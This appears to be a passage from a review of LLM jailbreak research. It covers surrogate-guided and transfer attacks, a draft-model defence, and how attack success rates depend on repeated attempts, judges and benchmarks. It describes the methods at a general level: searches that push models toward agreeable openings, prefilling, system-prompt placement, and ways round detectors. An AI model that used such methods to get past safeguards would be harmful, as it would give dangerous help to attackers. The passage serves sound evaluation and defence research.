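The researchers also set the temperature to zero, which gives each input a single fixed label. A surrogate trained on these labels learns which response is most likely, but not how close the model came to complying. Training on randomly sampled responses could capture this better, because the data would include similar inputs that the model accepted on some runs and refused on others.

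A small classifier labels each response only by whether it is a refusal, so a useless or nonsensical answer counts as a success. The same rule applied to the direct attack, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But a search that only tries to avoid refusals may produce more useless answers than one that aims for an agreeable opening, so the gap in harmful answers could be smaller than the gap between 22% and 70%.

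The method also worked less well on three other models, and the researchers offer a different explanation for each. The developers of Llama 3.1 8B adjusted the tone of its refusals, which makes its decisions harder to detect. Mistral 7B's developers describe it as having no moderation mechanism. Zephyr RMU has had dangerous knowledge removed through unlearning, so it can comply with a harmful request and still give a safe answer.

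### Predicting the answer and the harm separately

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, handle the gap between compliance and harm with two surrogates for each target. They attack models that read images as well as text, by making small changes to an image that accompanies a harmful question. One surrogate predicts whether the target will answer. The other predicts whether the answer will be harmful, assuming there is one. Together they give the chance of a harmful answer:

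P(harmful answer) = P(answer) × P(harmful | answer)

Suppose a model answers image A 90% of the time, but only 20% of those answers are harmful. It answers image B 50% of the time, and 60% of those answers are harmful. An attacker whose surrogate predicts only refusals would choose A, although B produces harmful answers 30% of the time and A only 18%.

Both surrogates are small image classifiers that the researchers trained on the target's observed behaviour. The search used them alongside Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model whose weights it had access to. To see what each surrogate contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time and tested the images on two other open models.

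| Surrogates used | Success on InternVL3.5-8B | Success on Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| Without the predictor of harm | 54.9% | 54.0% |
| Without the predictor of answers | 39.3% | 55.6% |

Removing either surrogate cut the success rate by 15 to 31 percentage points. On Qwen3-VL-8B, where the search didn't depend on surrogates, removing them made little difference. These results are good evidence that the two surrogates' predictions contain different information. They don't establish how often either surrogate was right, because rough predictions can still help a search if they usually steer it in a useful direction.

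### What 95% accuracy means when acceptances are rare

Suppose a search has produced 1,000 candidate inputs, and the target would accept 10 of them. If the attacker's surrogate is right 95% of the time, both on inputs the target accepts and on those it refuses, it will on average choose about 59 inputs, of which only 9 or 10 (about 16%) will work. The rest will be refused inputs that the surrogate misclassified.

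It correctly selects 9.5 of the 10 acceptable inputs on average. It also wrongly selects 5% of the other 990, which is 49.5. The attacker gets about 59 candidates, and the target accepts only 16% of them. In general, if a is the share of candidates that the target accepts and r is the surrogate's accuracy on each class, the share of selected candidates that work is:

r·a / (r·a + (1 − r)(1 − a))

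| Candidates the target accepts | Candidates selected out of 1,000 | Selected candidates that work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 95% |
| 10% | 140 | 68% |
| 1% | 59 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 51 | 2% |

The top row resembles the datasets that Noirot Ferrand and colleagues used for ordinary prompts, where about half the prompts were harmful. The lower rows resemble a search against a target that refuses nearly everything. The same surrogate looks excellent in the first setting and mostly wrong in the second, so a fidelity figure is useful only alongside the share of inputs the target accepted.

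Overall accuracy can be even more misleading. If 10 of 1,000 candidates are acceptable, a surrogate that always predicts a refusal is 99% accurate but selects no candidates.

The 95% surrogate still reduces the number of queries an attacker needs for each accepted input from about 100 to about six. If its accuracy rose to 99% on both classes, half of the candidates it selects would be accepted.

### When a search finds the surrogate's mistakes

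The 16% figure applies to an attacker who generates candidates without using the surrogate and then filters them once. A real search keeps the inputs with the highest predicted chance of success and produces new ones from them. In the example, the surrogate wrongly predicts success for about five in six of those inputs. If they share a feature that causes the error, many of the inputs produced from them will have it too.

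A surrogate might always predict acceptance for an odd phrasing that the target always refuses. If the phrasing occurs in one of every 1,000 ordinary candidates, it lowers the measured fidelity by at most 0.1 percentage points, which a tester would hardly notice. But once a search finds the phrasing, it can fill a whole generation of candidates with it. The target then refuses every candidate, and the success rate falls from 16% to zero.

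Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, describes a similar problem in white-box attacks, where the imperfect guide is the likelihood that the model's reply begins with a fixed opening, instead of a surrogate's prediction. With two existing methods, this likelihood kept improving in the last third of the search, while the success rate had largely stopped rising. Xiao then changed the search so that it no longer always kept the candidate with the best immediate score. With the same search budget, success on Llama 3 8B was 96.0%, compared with 20.5% for the standard method. A stalled success rate doesn't by itself prove that the search was exploiting errors, but the large gain from a different selection rule suggests that the immediate score was a poor guide.

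Surrogates that classify held-out prompts accurately can still have this problem. *Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte and colleagues, 2026) trained weight-based surrogates on the internal states of three models and used them to guide a search. The best surrogate for each model classified more than 99% of held-out prompts correctly, and accuracy was similar across most layers. Yet on Qwen-3.6-27B, the largest model, the search succeeded on only 28–32% of requests when the surrogates read the first layer, compared with 79–82% when they read the tenth.

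They also tested the two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, with the selection reversed, keeping the candidates to which the surrogate assigned the highest probability of refusal. The attack still succeeded on 89–99% of requests, depending on the surrogate, which is about as often as when it kept the candidates least likely to be refused. Random rewording and repeated attempts on the full model evidently accounted for most of the success. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of a good surrogate unless researchers also report the rate without the surrogate or with its predictions reversed.

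An attacker can correct some of the surrogate's mistakes by sending the candidates it selects to the target and retraining it on the results, as Jawad and colleagues do. Yao and colleagues also generate new training inputs from the cases where the surrogate and the target disagree most. These corrections require more queries, but checking the selected candidates is an efficient way to find mistakes. In the example, checking the 59 selected candidates would reveal about 50 of the surrogate's mistakes, while checking 59 random candidates would reveal about three.

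## When success on a substitute carries over to the target

Instead of training a surrogate classifier, an attacker can search for inputs that work on a proxy model, which is a whole language model used in place of the target. An input transfers if it also works on the target. Inputs can transfer to a model the attacker has never queried, but success on one model is often a poor guide to success on another.

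### Pure transfer and hybrid attacks

An attack is pure transfer if the attacker sends nothing to the target before the final attempt. In a hybrid attack, the attacker uses the substitute to generate candidate inputs and feedback from the target to choose which ones to keep.

Suppose 5% of the inputs that work on a proxy also work on the target. An attacker with one attempt succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker who can try 50 of these inputs and see the results has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works, assuming the inputs succeed or fail independently. The proxy is equally good in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the target's responses. A high success rate in a hybrid attack is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who gets no feedback.

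Transfer rates also depend on the denominator. If an attacker tries 100 inputs on the proxy, 40 work there and 10 of those also work on the target, the transfer rate is 10% measured over all inputs and 25% measured over the inputs that worked on the proxy.

### PAL, a hybrid attack from 2024

*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) used an open model, Vicuna-7B, to propose and shortlist changes to an input. It then used log-probabilities from the target to choose which candidate to keep. OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at the time, so the attack relied on the logit-bias calculation described earlier.

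The researchers tested 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, with up to 25,000 queries per request. Two researchers read the responses and counted a request as a success if any response during the search gave clearly harmful help. The team also attacked Llama-2-7B, an open model, as if they could access it only through OpenAI's interface.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 |
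|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (text feedback only) | 4% | 80% | 58% |
| Random search, no proxy | 26% | Not tested | Not tested |
| PAL, fixed proxy | 48% | 78% | 70% |
| PAL, proxy fine-tuned during the search | 42% | 84% | 74% |

The paper reports two success rates on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 84% and 74%, because it tested two versions of the model. The later version was harder to jailbreak with both TAP and PAL.

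The abstract compares PAL's results with 4% for the best earlier attack, but that figure is only for TAP on Llama 2. On the June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, TAP reached 80%, so PAL's lead was two requests out of 50. The scoring may also have favoured PAL slightly, because TAP's developers got both TAP figures by reading only the highest-rated response to each request, while Sitawarin and colleagues read all of PAL's responses.

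Like PAL, the random search used the target's log-probabilities to choose among changes, but it generated those changes at random, without a proxy. It succeeded on 26% of requests, compared with 48% for PAL, so feedback from the target accounted for much of PAL's success. The proxy added 22 percentage points, or 11 requests. Each success cost about $0.60 without the proxy and $1.54 with it.

This comparison covers only one target and omits the opposite case, in which the proxy chooses the inputs without feedback from the target. The results therefore can't show how well PAL's proxy would work against an interface that returns no probabilities.

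Some evidence suggests that the proxy would have been an unreliable guide without fine-tuning. In a test with Llama-2-13B as the target, Sitawarin and colleagues tracked how likely each model was to produce the agreeable opening the search was aiming for. As the search made the opening more likely on the target, it often became less likely on the proxy. After the proxy was fine-tuned on the target's responses, the two likelihoods moved together. The researchers suspect that the models' scores agree across random candidates but not among the best candidates at each step, which are the ones that matter to the search. Even so, fine-tuning changed the number of successes by no more than three in either direction.

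The log-probabilities were also an imperfect guide. The November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the opening word for word in only 6 of the 37 successful attacks.

### Several open models, no feedback

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, tested transfer without using the target to guide the search. They scored each input using log-probabilities from up to three open models at once. For each request, they then sent a closed model up to 20 of the inputs that had worked on the open models.

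Earlier attacks on several models relied on gradients, so the models usually had to share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. This search doesn't use gradients, so it could combine models with different tokenizers.

| Models used in the search | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 51.2% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.7% | 9.8% | 22.0% |
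| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.2% | 14.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

The paper's headline results are 82.9%, 22.0% and 51.2%, but no single set of models achieved all three. An attacker without feedback would have to choose a set in advance. The set that did best on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini did worse on GPT-4 Turbo than Llama 2 or Llama 3 did alone.

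The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 41 requests, so small differences mean little. Combining models helped most on Gemini, where the best combination succeeded on eight more requests than the best single model.

Nurlanov and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusion that combining tokenizers is the main reason for the improvement. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 in the set of three raised the number of successes on GPT-4 Turbo from 5 to 9 but lowered it on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 34 to 25. Those two targets use the same tokenizer, so something else must explain the opposite effects.

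Allowing 20 attempts also makes these figures higher than they would be with one. In a direct attack on Llama 2, cutting the final attempts to one lowered the success rate only from 80% to 78%, but the researchers had already checked the inputs on the target itself. A first attempt on an unfamiliar model is probably much less reliable. All three closed models date from 2023 or 2024, and the study didn't test systems with separate input or output filters.

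### Three explanations of transfer

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest two reasons why an input found on one company's model may work on another's. First, many models learn from overlapping text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some start from the same base model. Second, developers train open models on the responses of closed ones, a form of distillation, so a proxy may partly copy its target. A third explanation is that models come to represent text in similar ways internally. This is compatible with the first two, since shared data or distillation could cause the similarity.

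The cleanest evidence on shared data comes from image classifiers. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten classifiers with the same design on the same images, changing only the random seed. Altered images that fooled the attacked classifiers fooled the others at similar or slightly lower rates. Shared data and design can therefore be enough for transfer. Testing whether shared data is necessary would require models trained on separate data.

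In tests by Nurlanov and colleagues, Vicuna tied with Llama 3 as the worst proxy for GPT-3.5 Turbo among the four single models, even though Vicuna's developers trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT. If distillation explained most transfer, Vicuna should have been an unusually good proxy. The result is only moderate evidence against that explanation, because Vicuna was also the quickest of the four to jailbreak, so inputs that work on it may be too weak for other models.

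### Testing shared representations

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the third explanation on 20 open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, a separate study from the one on rare harmful responses. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and drew ten responses from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting inputs. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. They measured an input's strength as the average score of the source model's responses, and counted the input as successful on the target if the target's best response scored at least 0.5.

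To compare two models, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, which they called its nearest neighbours. They then calculated how far the two models' neighbours overlapped:

similarity = neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in either model

If the models agree on 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, there are 150 different neighbours in total, and the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't directly depend on how either model refuses.

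No pair of very similar models had weak transfer. Transfer varied widely among less similar pairs, and the relationship between similarity and transfer was closer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The study covers 380 pairs, but it counts each pair once in each direction and averages the two results, so there are 190 distinct comparisons.

Transfer was measured by AUROC, which reflects how well inputs' strength on the source model ranks them by their chance of success on the target. A pair of models could therefore score well even if few inputs succeeded on the target. Models from the same family also tend to share training data, so the correlation can't separate the effect of shared representations from that of shared data.

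The researchers then tried to make models more similar. They trained each of three "student" models on a different model's responses to 52,000 harmless instructions, and added the student's own refusals so that it wouldn't lose its ability to refuse. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. Transfer increased in all three pairs, both for the existing jailbreaks and new ones the researchers developed on the student.

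This is good evidence that distillation can increase transfer. The attacker here falls between a fully hybrid attacker and one with no access, because they query the target only with harmless requests and learn nothing directly about what the target refuses.

The result for existing jailbreaks is harder to interpret because training changed neither the inputs nor the target, only which inputs counted as strong on the student. If training made the student harder to jailbreak, only the most powerful inputs would still have counted, and their average success on the target would have risen even if the models were no more alike. Comparing this student with one trained on a different model's responses would help to separate this effect from that of greater similarity.

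Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it also can't explain why transfer works better in one direction than the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied suffixes, short strings of text that an attacker adds to a request. Suffixes developed on Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B than suffixes developed on Qwen worked on Llama. Llama was the harder model to jailbreak, so its suffixes may have been stronger. Qwen may also have been easier to jailbreak with suffixes from any source.

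Ball and colleagues looked for the effect of successful suffixes on a model's internal state. They defined a refusal direction v as the average state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. If a is the state for a request on its own and a′ is the state with the suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is:

push = a · v − a′ · v

In one study, researchers generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. Suffixes that pushed the model's activations further from the refusal direction transferred more often, and requests that were less aligned with that direction before a suffix was added were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix for one worked on the other. Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on a single model, so it is less informative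 about transfer between models.

### Images that failed to transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models that read both images and text in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). They adjusted images until the attacked model gave harmful answers to accompanying questions. This worked on every model they attacked, but the images had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same language model or image-processing component. An image developed on eight models at once worked on all eight and failed on every model outside the group.

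They found partial transfer only between near-copies. In one test, the other models shared the attacked model's starting point and differed only in having extra training data. The attack image raised their scores for harmful, helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. In another test, they developed an image on a model that had been through its training data once. After two more passes through the data, the model scored about 40% with the image, not far above its usual 30%.

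Attacking eight close relatives of the target usually brought the score near the maximum, but few attackers would have that many for a closed model. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. The image attacks by Zhang, Hu and colleagues in the previous section succeeded on other models, but they used surrogates trained on each target's behaviour.

Gupta and colleagues explain the failures by distinguishing between changes to the input and changes to a model's internal representation of it. They describe a simplified model as f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ turns the input into a list of H numbers and w turns those numbers into an output. A second model can give exactly the same outputs while using a rotated version of the numbers:

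φ′(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), w′ = Qᵀw

Because the two models agree on every input, any change to the input affects them equally. But if the attacker instead adds the same change δ to each model's internal numbers, the first model's output shifts by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If the rotation Q is random, the second shift is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one. When δ is the strongest attack of its size on the first model, the second shift is on average about √(2/(πH)) times as large as the first, or about 1% for H = 4,096.

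In the models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, a connecting component converts each image into numbers for the language model. Gupta and colleagues found that these numbers differ greatly between models, so an image behaves much like a change to the model's internal representation. Text is the same for every model. When they developed text suffixes on two of these models and tried them on 14 others, some attacks reached 100% success, but a single suffix could succeed every time on one model and never on another.

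They also tested learned numerical inputs, which go directly into a language model and don't correspond to any words. These inputs jailbroke the attacked model but mostly failed on models from other developers. The inputs did transfer among 13 versions of a small Llama 3 model with different amounts and kinds of fine-tuning. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a model's parent is a better proxy than an unrelated model. The classifiers described in the previous section are even closer substitutes because they are extracted from the target itself.

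The theory is consistent with the results on shared representations, because the neighbour-based similarity measure ignores rotation. Two models whose representations differ only by a rotation would have a similarity of 1, since every prompt would have the same neighbours in both. Text attacks would transfer perfectly between them, but attacks on their internal representations would usually fail to transfer.

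### Small models as an early warning

Defenders can use transfer too. If a jailbreak aimed at a large model also works on a small one, the small model's response can reveal the attack before the large model responds. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built a defence on this idea in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*. A small "draft" model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and a guard classifier labels each one safe or unsafe. In the main tests, the system blocked the prompt if the classifier labelled more than 15% of the drafts unsafe, or at least four of the 20. The quality of the drafts matters little because users never see them.

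The researchers tested the defence with jailbreaks for three large models, including Llama 3 70B. The two draft models in the main tests, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, are about 500 times smaller than Llama 3 70B. The transfer rate varied greatly with the attack. With GCG, which uses gradients, it reached 88% for some pairs of models. With AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts over many generations, the rate peaked at 53% and was mostly below 20%.

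The defence can work even when only some drafts are unsafe, because harmless prompts almost never produced unsafe drafts. If a jailbreak produces an unsafe draft half the time, the chance of at least four unsafe drafts in 20 is over 99%, assuming the drafts are independent. If it produces one 20% of the time, the chance is 59%, and at 10% it is 13%.

Cai and colleagues compared their system with the same guard classifier reading only the prompt. With OPT-125M as the draft model, the rate of missed attacks fell by 32.4% on average. The reduction was 57% for GCG but only 7.74% for AutoDAN, so the benefit depends heavily on the kind of attack.

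On average, the draft system's rate of missed attacks was 17.38% lower than that of a guard that waits for the large model's full response, but the results varied so much that the draft system was not reliably better at catching attacks. It had a clearer advantage in speed, detecting AutoDAN attacks on Llama 3 in under a second, while the guard took 101.6 seconds.

The system let through 98% of harmless prompts, the same share as the guard reading only the prompt, but these were ordinary problem-solving tasks. Harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as those in OR-Bench, would be a harder test.

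OPT-125M had no training to refuse harmful requests, so it might produce unsafe text even without a jailbreak. A defender could still use that text as a warning, but detecting attacks in that case wouldn't show that the jailbreak itself had worked on both models.

An attacker who knows about the draft model could look for inputs that jailbreak the large model but produce harmless drafts. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the two models have different vocabularies, but they didn't test this claim. Different vocabularies are probably less of an obstacle than they suggest, because the search by Nurlanov and colleagues worked across several. However, that search looked for inputs that succeed on every model, which is a different task from finding inputs that succeed on one model and fail on another.

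## Attack success rates and what they assume

Besides the attack itself, an attack success rate (ASR) depends on the target model and its settings, the set of harmful requests, the judge, the number of attempts and the attacker's access. Changing any of these can move the figure by tens of percentage points.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reports two success rates for one attack on Claude 2.0, an early Anthropic model. With the whole input in the user's message, the attack succeeded on 2% of requests at the first attempt. With part of it in the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives the model before a conversation starts), it succeeded on 90%. A developer with an API account can write the system prompt, but someone using a finished chat product usually can't, so the 90% figure applies to the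 first attacker and the 2% figure to the second.

### How repeated attempts raise the rate

Suppose the target model accepts an input 1% of the time. With one attempt, the chance of success is 1%. If a test allows fifty attempts and counts the best response, the attack fails only when all fifty responses fail. The chance of success is therefore 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. For an acceptance probability p and N independent attempts, the formula is:

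P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

ASR@1 is the attack success rate with one attempt per request, and ASR@N is the share of requests with at least one success in N attempts. Two models with the same ASR@1 can have different values of ASR@N. If a model accepts each of 100 requests 1% of the time, its expected ASR@1 is 1% and its expected ASR@50 is 39%. If another model always accepts one of the requests and never accepts the other 99, both rates are 1%.

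Papers sometimes compare success rates measured with very different values of N. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings. Its developers reported an ASR of 89%, against 31% for the gradient-based attack GCG. But they drew 392 responses per request for their own method and used a scoring model to pick the best, while they drew only one for GCG. With 392 attempts, an input that the model accepts 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have tried 392 of the inputs that GCG produced during its search.

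They then reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The single-attempt rate stayed at around 20% under most sampling settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others that had almost no chance of success a small one, and repeated sampling can turn that small chance into a success.

An attack that gets many attempts should have to beat the plain request repeated the same number of times. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at temperature 2.0, 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on this model, the best reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most stayed below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the five-point gap is weak evidence that the best method did better than plain requests. A temperature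 of 2.0 is also unusually high and can produce garbled text, which some judges wrongly score as compliance.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a similar result at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. When Llama 2 7B answered 50 plain harmful requests once each, none of their three judges found a success. When it answered each request 100 times, the judge with the lowest figure found at least one success for half of the requests. From an informal reading, one of the researchers estimated the share at about 42%.

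### When the budget changes the ranking

An attack that succeeds less often on the first attempt can succeed more often over many attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested attacks on GPT-4.1 mini with 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write additions to a request, did better on the first attempt than an attack that randomly changes the request's letters. The random changes were ahead by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, against 75.2% for ADV-LLM. Random changes probably have a small chance of success on most requests, while ADV-LLM works quickly on some and hardly ever on others.

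The ranking of two attacks on the open model Vicuna 7B reversed when Nguyen and colleagues changed how many responses each attack could draw. At first, an attack that rewrites the request could draw up to 25 responses, and it succeeded on 64% of requests. DeepInception, which wraps the request in fiction, got one response and succeeded on 32%. When each attack could draw at most five responses, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

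Running 1,000 attempts on every request is expensive, so Feng and colleagues looked for a way to predict the result from fewer. They assume that acceptance probabilities vary across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that haven't yet succeeded then shrinks roughly as a power of the number of attempts:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

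Here n is the number of attempts actually made, and α comes from how the observed successes are spread across requests. If 40% of requests have had no success after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% will still have had none after 1,000. The ASR therefore rises from 60% to about 84%.

A simpler method estimates each request's acceptance probability from the 100 attempts and puts it into the earlier formula. A request with no successes gets a probability of zero, so its predicted success rate stays at zero for any number of attempts. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, this method's estimates of the true ASR@1000 were off by 12.0 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for the new method. "True" here means the rate based on the judge's verdicts over 1,000 attempts, including its mistakes.

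### How much depends on the judge

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models and used three judges to evaluate the responses. The first counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was Qwen3-30B, a language model that scored how specific and convincing each response was. The table shows results for four of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

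| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rephrasing (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna responses that their scoring model had selected, and 31 of them simply translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase but doesn't help with the request. The trained classifier isn't just more lenient than Qwen3, because it found no successes for DeepInception. In the test with 100 repeated requests, one of the researchers informally reviewed the cases Qwen3 had counted as successes and largely agreed, but the study didn't validate Qwen3's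 verdicts against independent human labels. Qwen3 also helped to run the PAP and PAIR attacks, so its results aren't necessarily accurate either.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes on a single-attempt ASR. If s is the true success rate, the judge will on average report:

expected ASR = TPR × s + FPR × (1 − s)

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it recognizes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, the attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On one model, the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, which gives a measured attack success rate (ASR) of 46%. On the other, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 30%, so the measured ASR is 60%. The models are equally vulnerable to the attack,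 so the gap comes entirely from the judge's errors, and reporting its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this.

False positives also build up over repeated attempts. Suppose a model never complies, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of its responses as successes. If these errors are independent, the measured ASR over fifty attempts will be 39%, the same as if the model had complied 1% of the time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this kind of error by collecting human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models under five attacks. An automated judge had already flagged every response as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of truly harmful and harmless responses, four other widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

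Judges could still beat chance on a whole test, because the sample left out the plain refusals, which are the easiest to classify. But an ASR counts the flagged responses as successes, and people rated 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper swaps the percentages for these counts, but if the counts are right, only 22% of the flagged responses were real successes. The labellers weren't especially strict, since they counted a response as harmful even if it tried to comply but got the facts wrong.

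Best-of-N, which can draw up to 10,000 responses per request, had the highest ASR in one of the paper's comparisons. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that people also called harmful). This correction may be too large. If 20% of flagged responses are real successes and a request has five flagged responses, the chance that at least one is real is 67%, assuming independence. The paper makes a similar point when it recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

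Judges can also miss successful attacks. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of a response could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful responses a judge missed. When they altered responses specifically to make the judge misclassify them, some judges classified every harmful response as safe. A low ASR can therefore result from the judge's errors even when the model is easy to attack.

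Adding more judges only partly helps, because they can share the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. Sometimes no judge is best in every respect. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, a GPT-based judge flagged far fewer harmless answers than Llama Guard did but agreed less with people overall.

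Results are more encouraging when researchers define success precisely. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models go along with breaches of research integrity, and it gives its judges an explicit rubric. Its two AI judges agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 responses, and three people all agreed on 88.3% of a sample of 1,000. Agreement was lowest for prompts that disguised their purpose, as many jailbreaks do. The most useful check on a judge is probably to have people label responses from the same target and the same attack.

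### Requests that aren't harmful

The 160 requests in the comparison of 17 jailbreak methods were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. With no jailbreak and a single attempt, Llama 2 7B answered 31% of them and Vicuna 7B 52%, and in some categories the rate was between 80% and 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocent, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline.

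This also weakens their 83% figure for repeated plain requests, which came from the same set. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2 7B answered none of 50 plain AdvBench requests at the first attempt. The tests also used different judges, but the difference in requests probably explains much of the gap between 31% and zero.

### What a rate of 100% shows

Andriushchenko and colleagues reported a 100% attack success rate on many leading models of 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and counted an attack as successful only when the GPT-4 judge scored the response 10 out of 10. Where they could read log-probabilities, they combined a hand-written template with a search that made an agreeable first word more likely. The search ran for up to 10,000 steps with up to 10 restarts, although one restart was usually enough.

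| Target | Access listed | Template alone | Template and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Full | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | Full | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Log-probabilities | 100% | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Log-probabilities | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Log-probabilities | 72% | 100% |

The access column lists what was available, and some attacks used less. The researchers had the weights of the open models, but their search needed only log-probabilities. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't need even those, so its 100% success rate can't be used to judge how much log-probabilities help. On some targets, the template accounted for much of the success, as in the ablation by Fu and colleagues.

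The researchers also adapted the template to the target. Their standard template scored 0% on GPT-4o, and the 72% in the table comes from a replacement that they refined by hand with the help of log-probabilities. On R2D2, an open model trained to resist automated attacks, search reached 12% with the standard template and 100% with a different one. A count of search steps leaves out this human effort, which is part of the budget. If Fu and colleagues didn't adapt the template to GPT-4.1, that may explain why they got only 12% from the same attack on that model.

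Anthropic's models returned no log-probabilities, so the researchers attacked them either with inputs developed on GPT-4 or through an interface feature that let users write the beginning of the model's response. On Claude 3 Opus, the transferred inputs succeeded on 0% of requests even with 100 restarts, while attacks using the interface feature succeeded on 100%. Both are correct ASRs for the same model, requests and judge, but the 100% figure wouldn't apply to a product that doesn't offer the feature.

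Claude 2.1 was the hardest target. The attack success rate against it was 14% with one restart, 64% with 10 and 100% with 100. But the researchers read the responses and found several false positives. In two examples, the model had repeated the requested outline without filling in the steps, and GPT-4, as judge, still gave both the top score. The paper includes a warning about the 100% figure. The researchers also compared four judges on ten other models, and all the success rates were between 86% and 100%, so judge errors of this kind are unlikely to account for most of the results.

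For each of the 50 requests, the researchers found at least one input that produced a response GPT-4 rated as fully compliant. This is strong evidence that safety training alone didn't protect these models from an attacker who had that much access, time and skill, and whose account wasn't banned. It doesn't show that any one input worked reliably. The researchers also warn that a score of 10 doesn't always mean the content would help an attacker. They expected their methods to be useful against systems with separate harm detectors, but they didn't test this.

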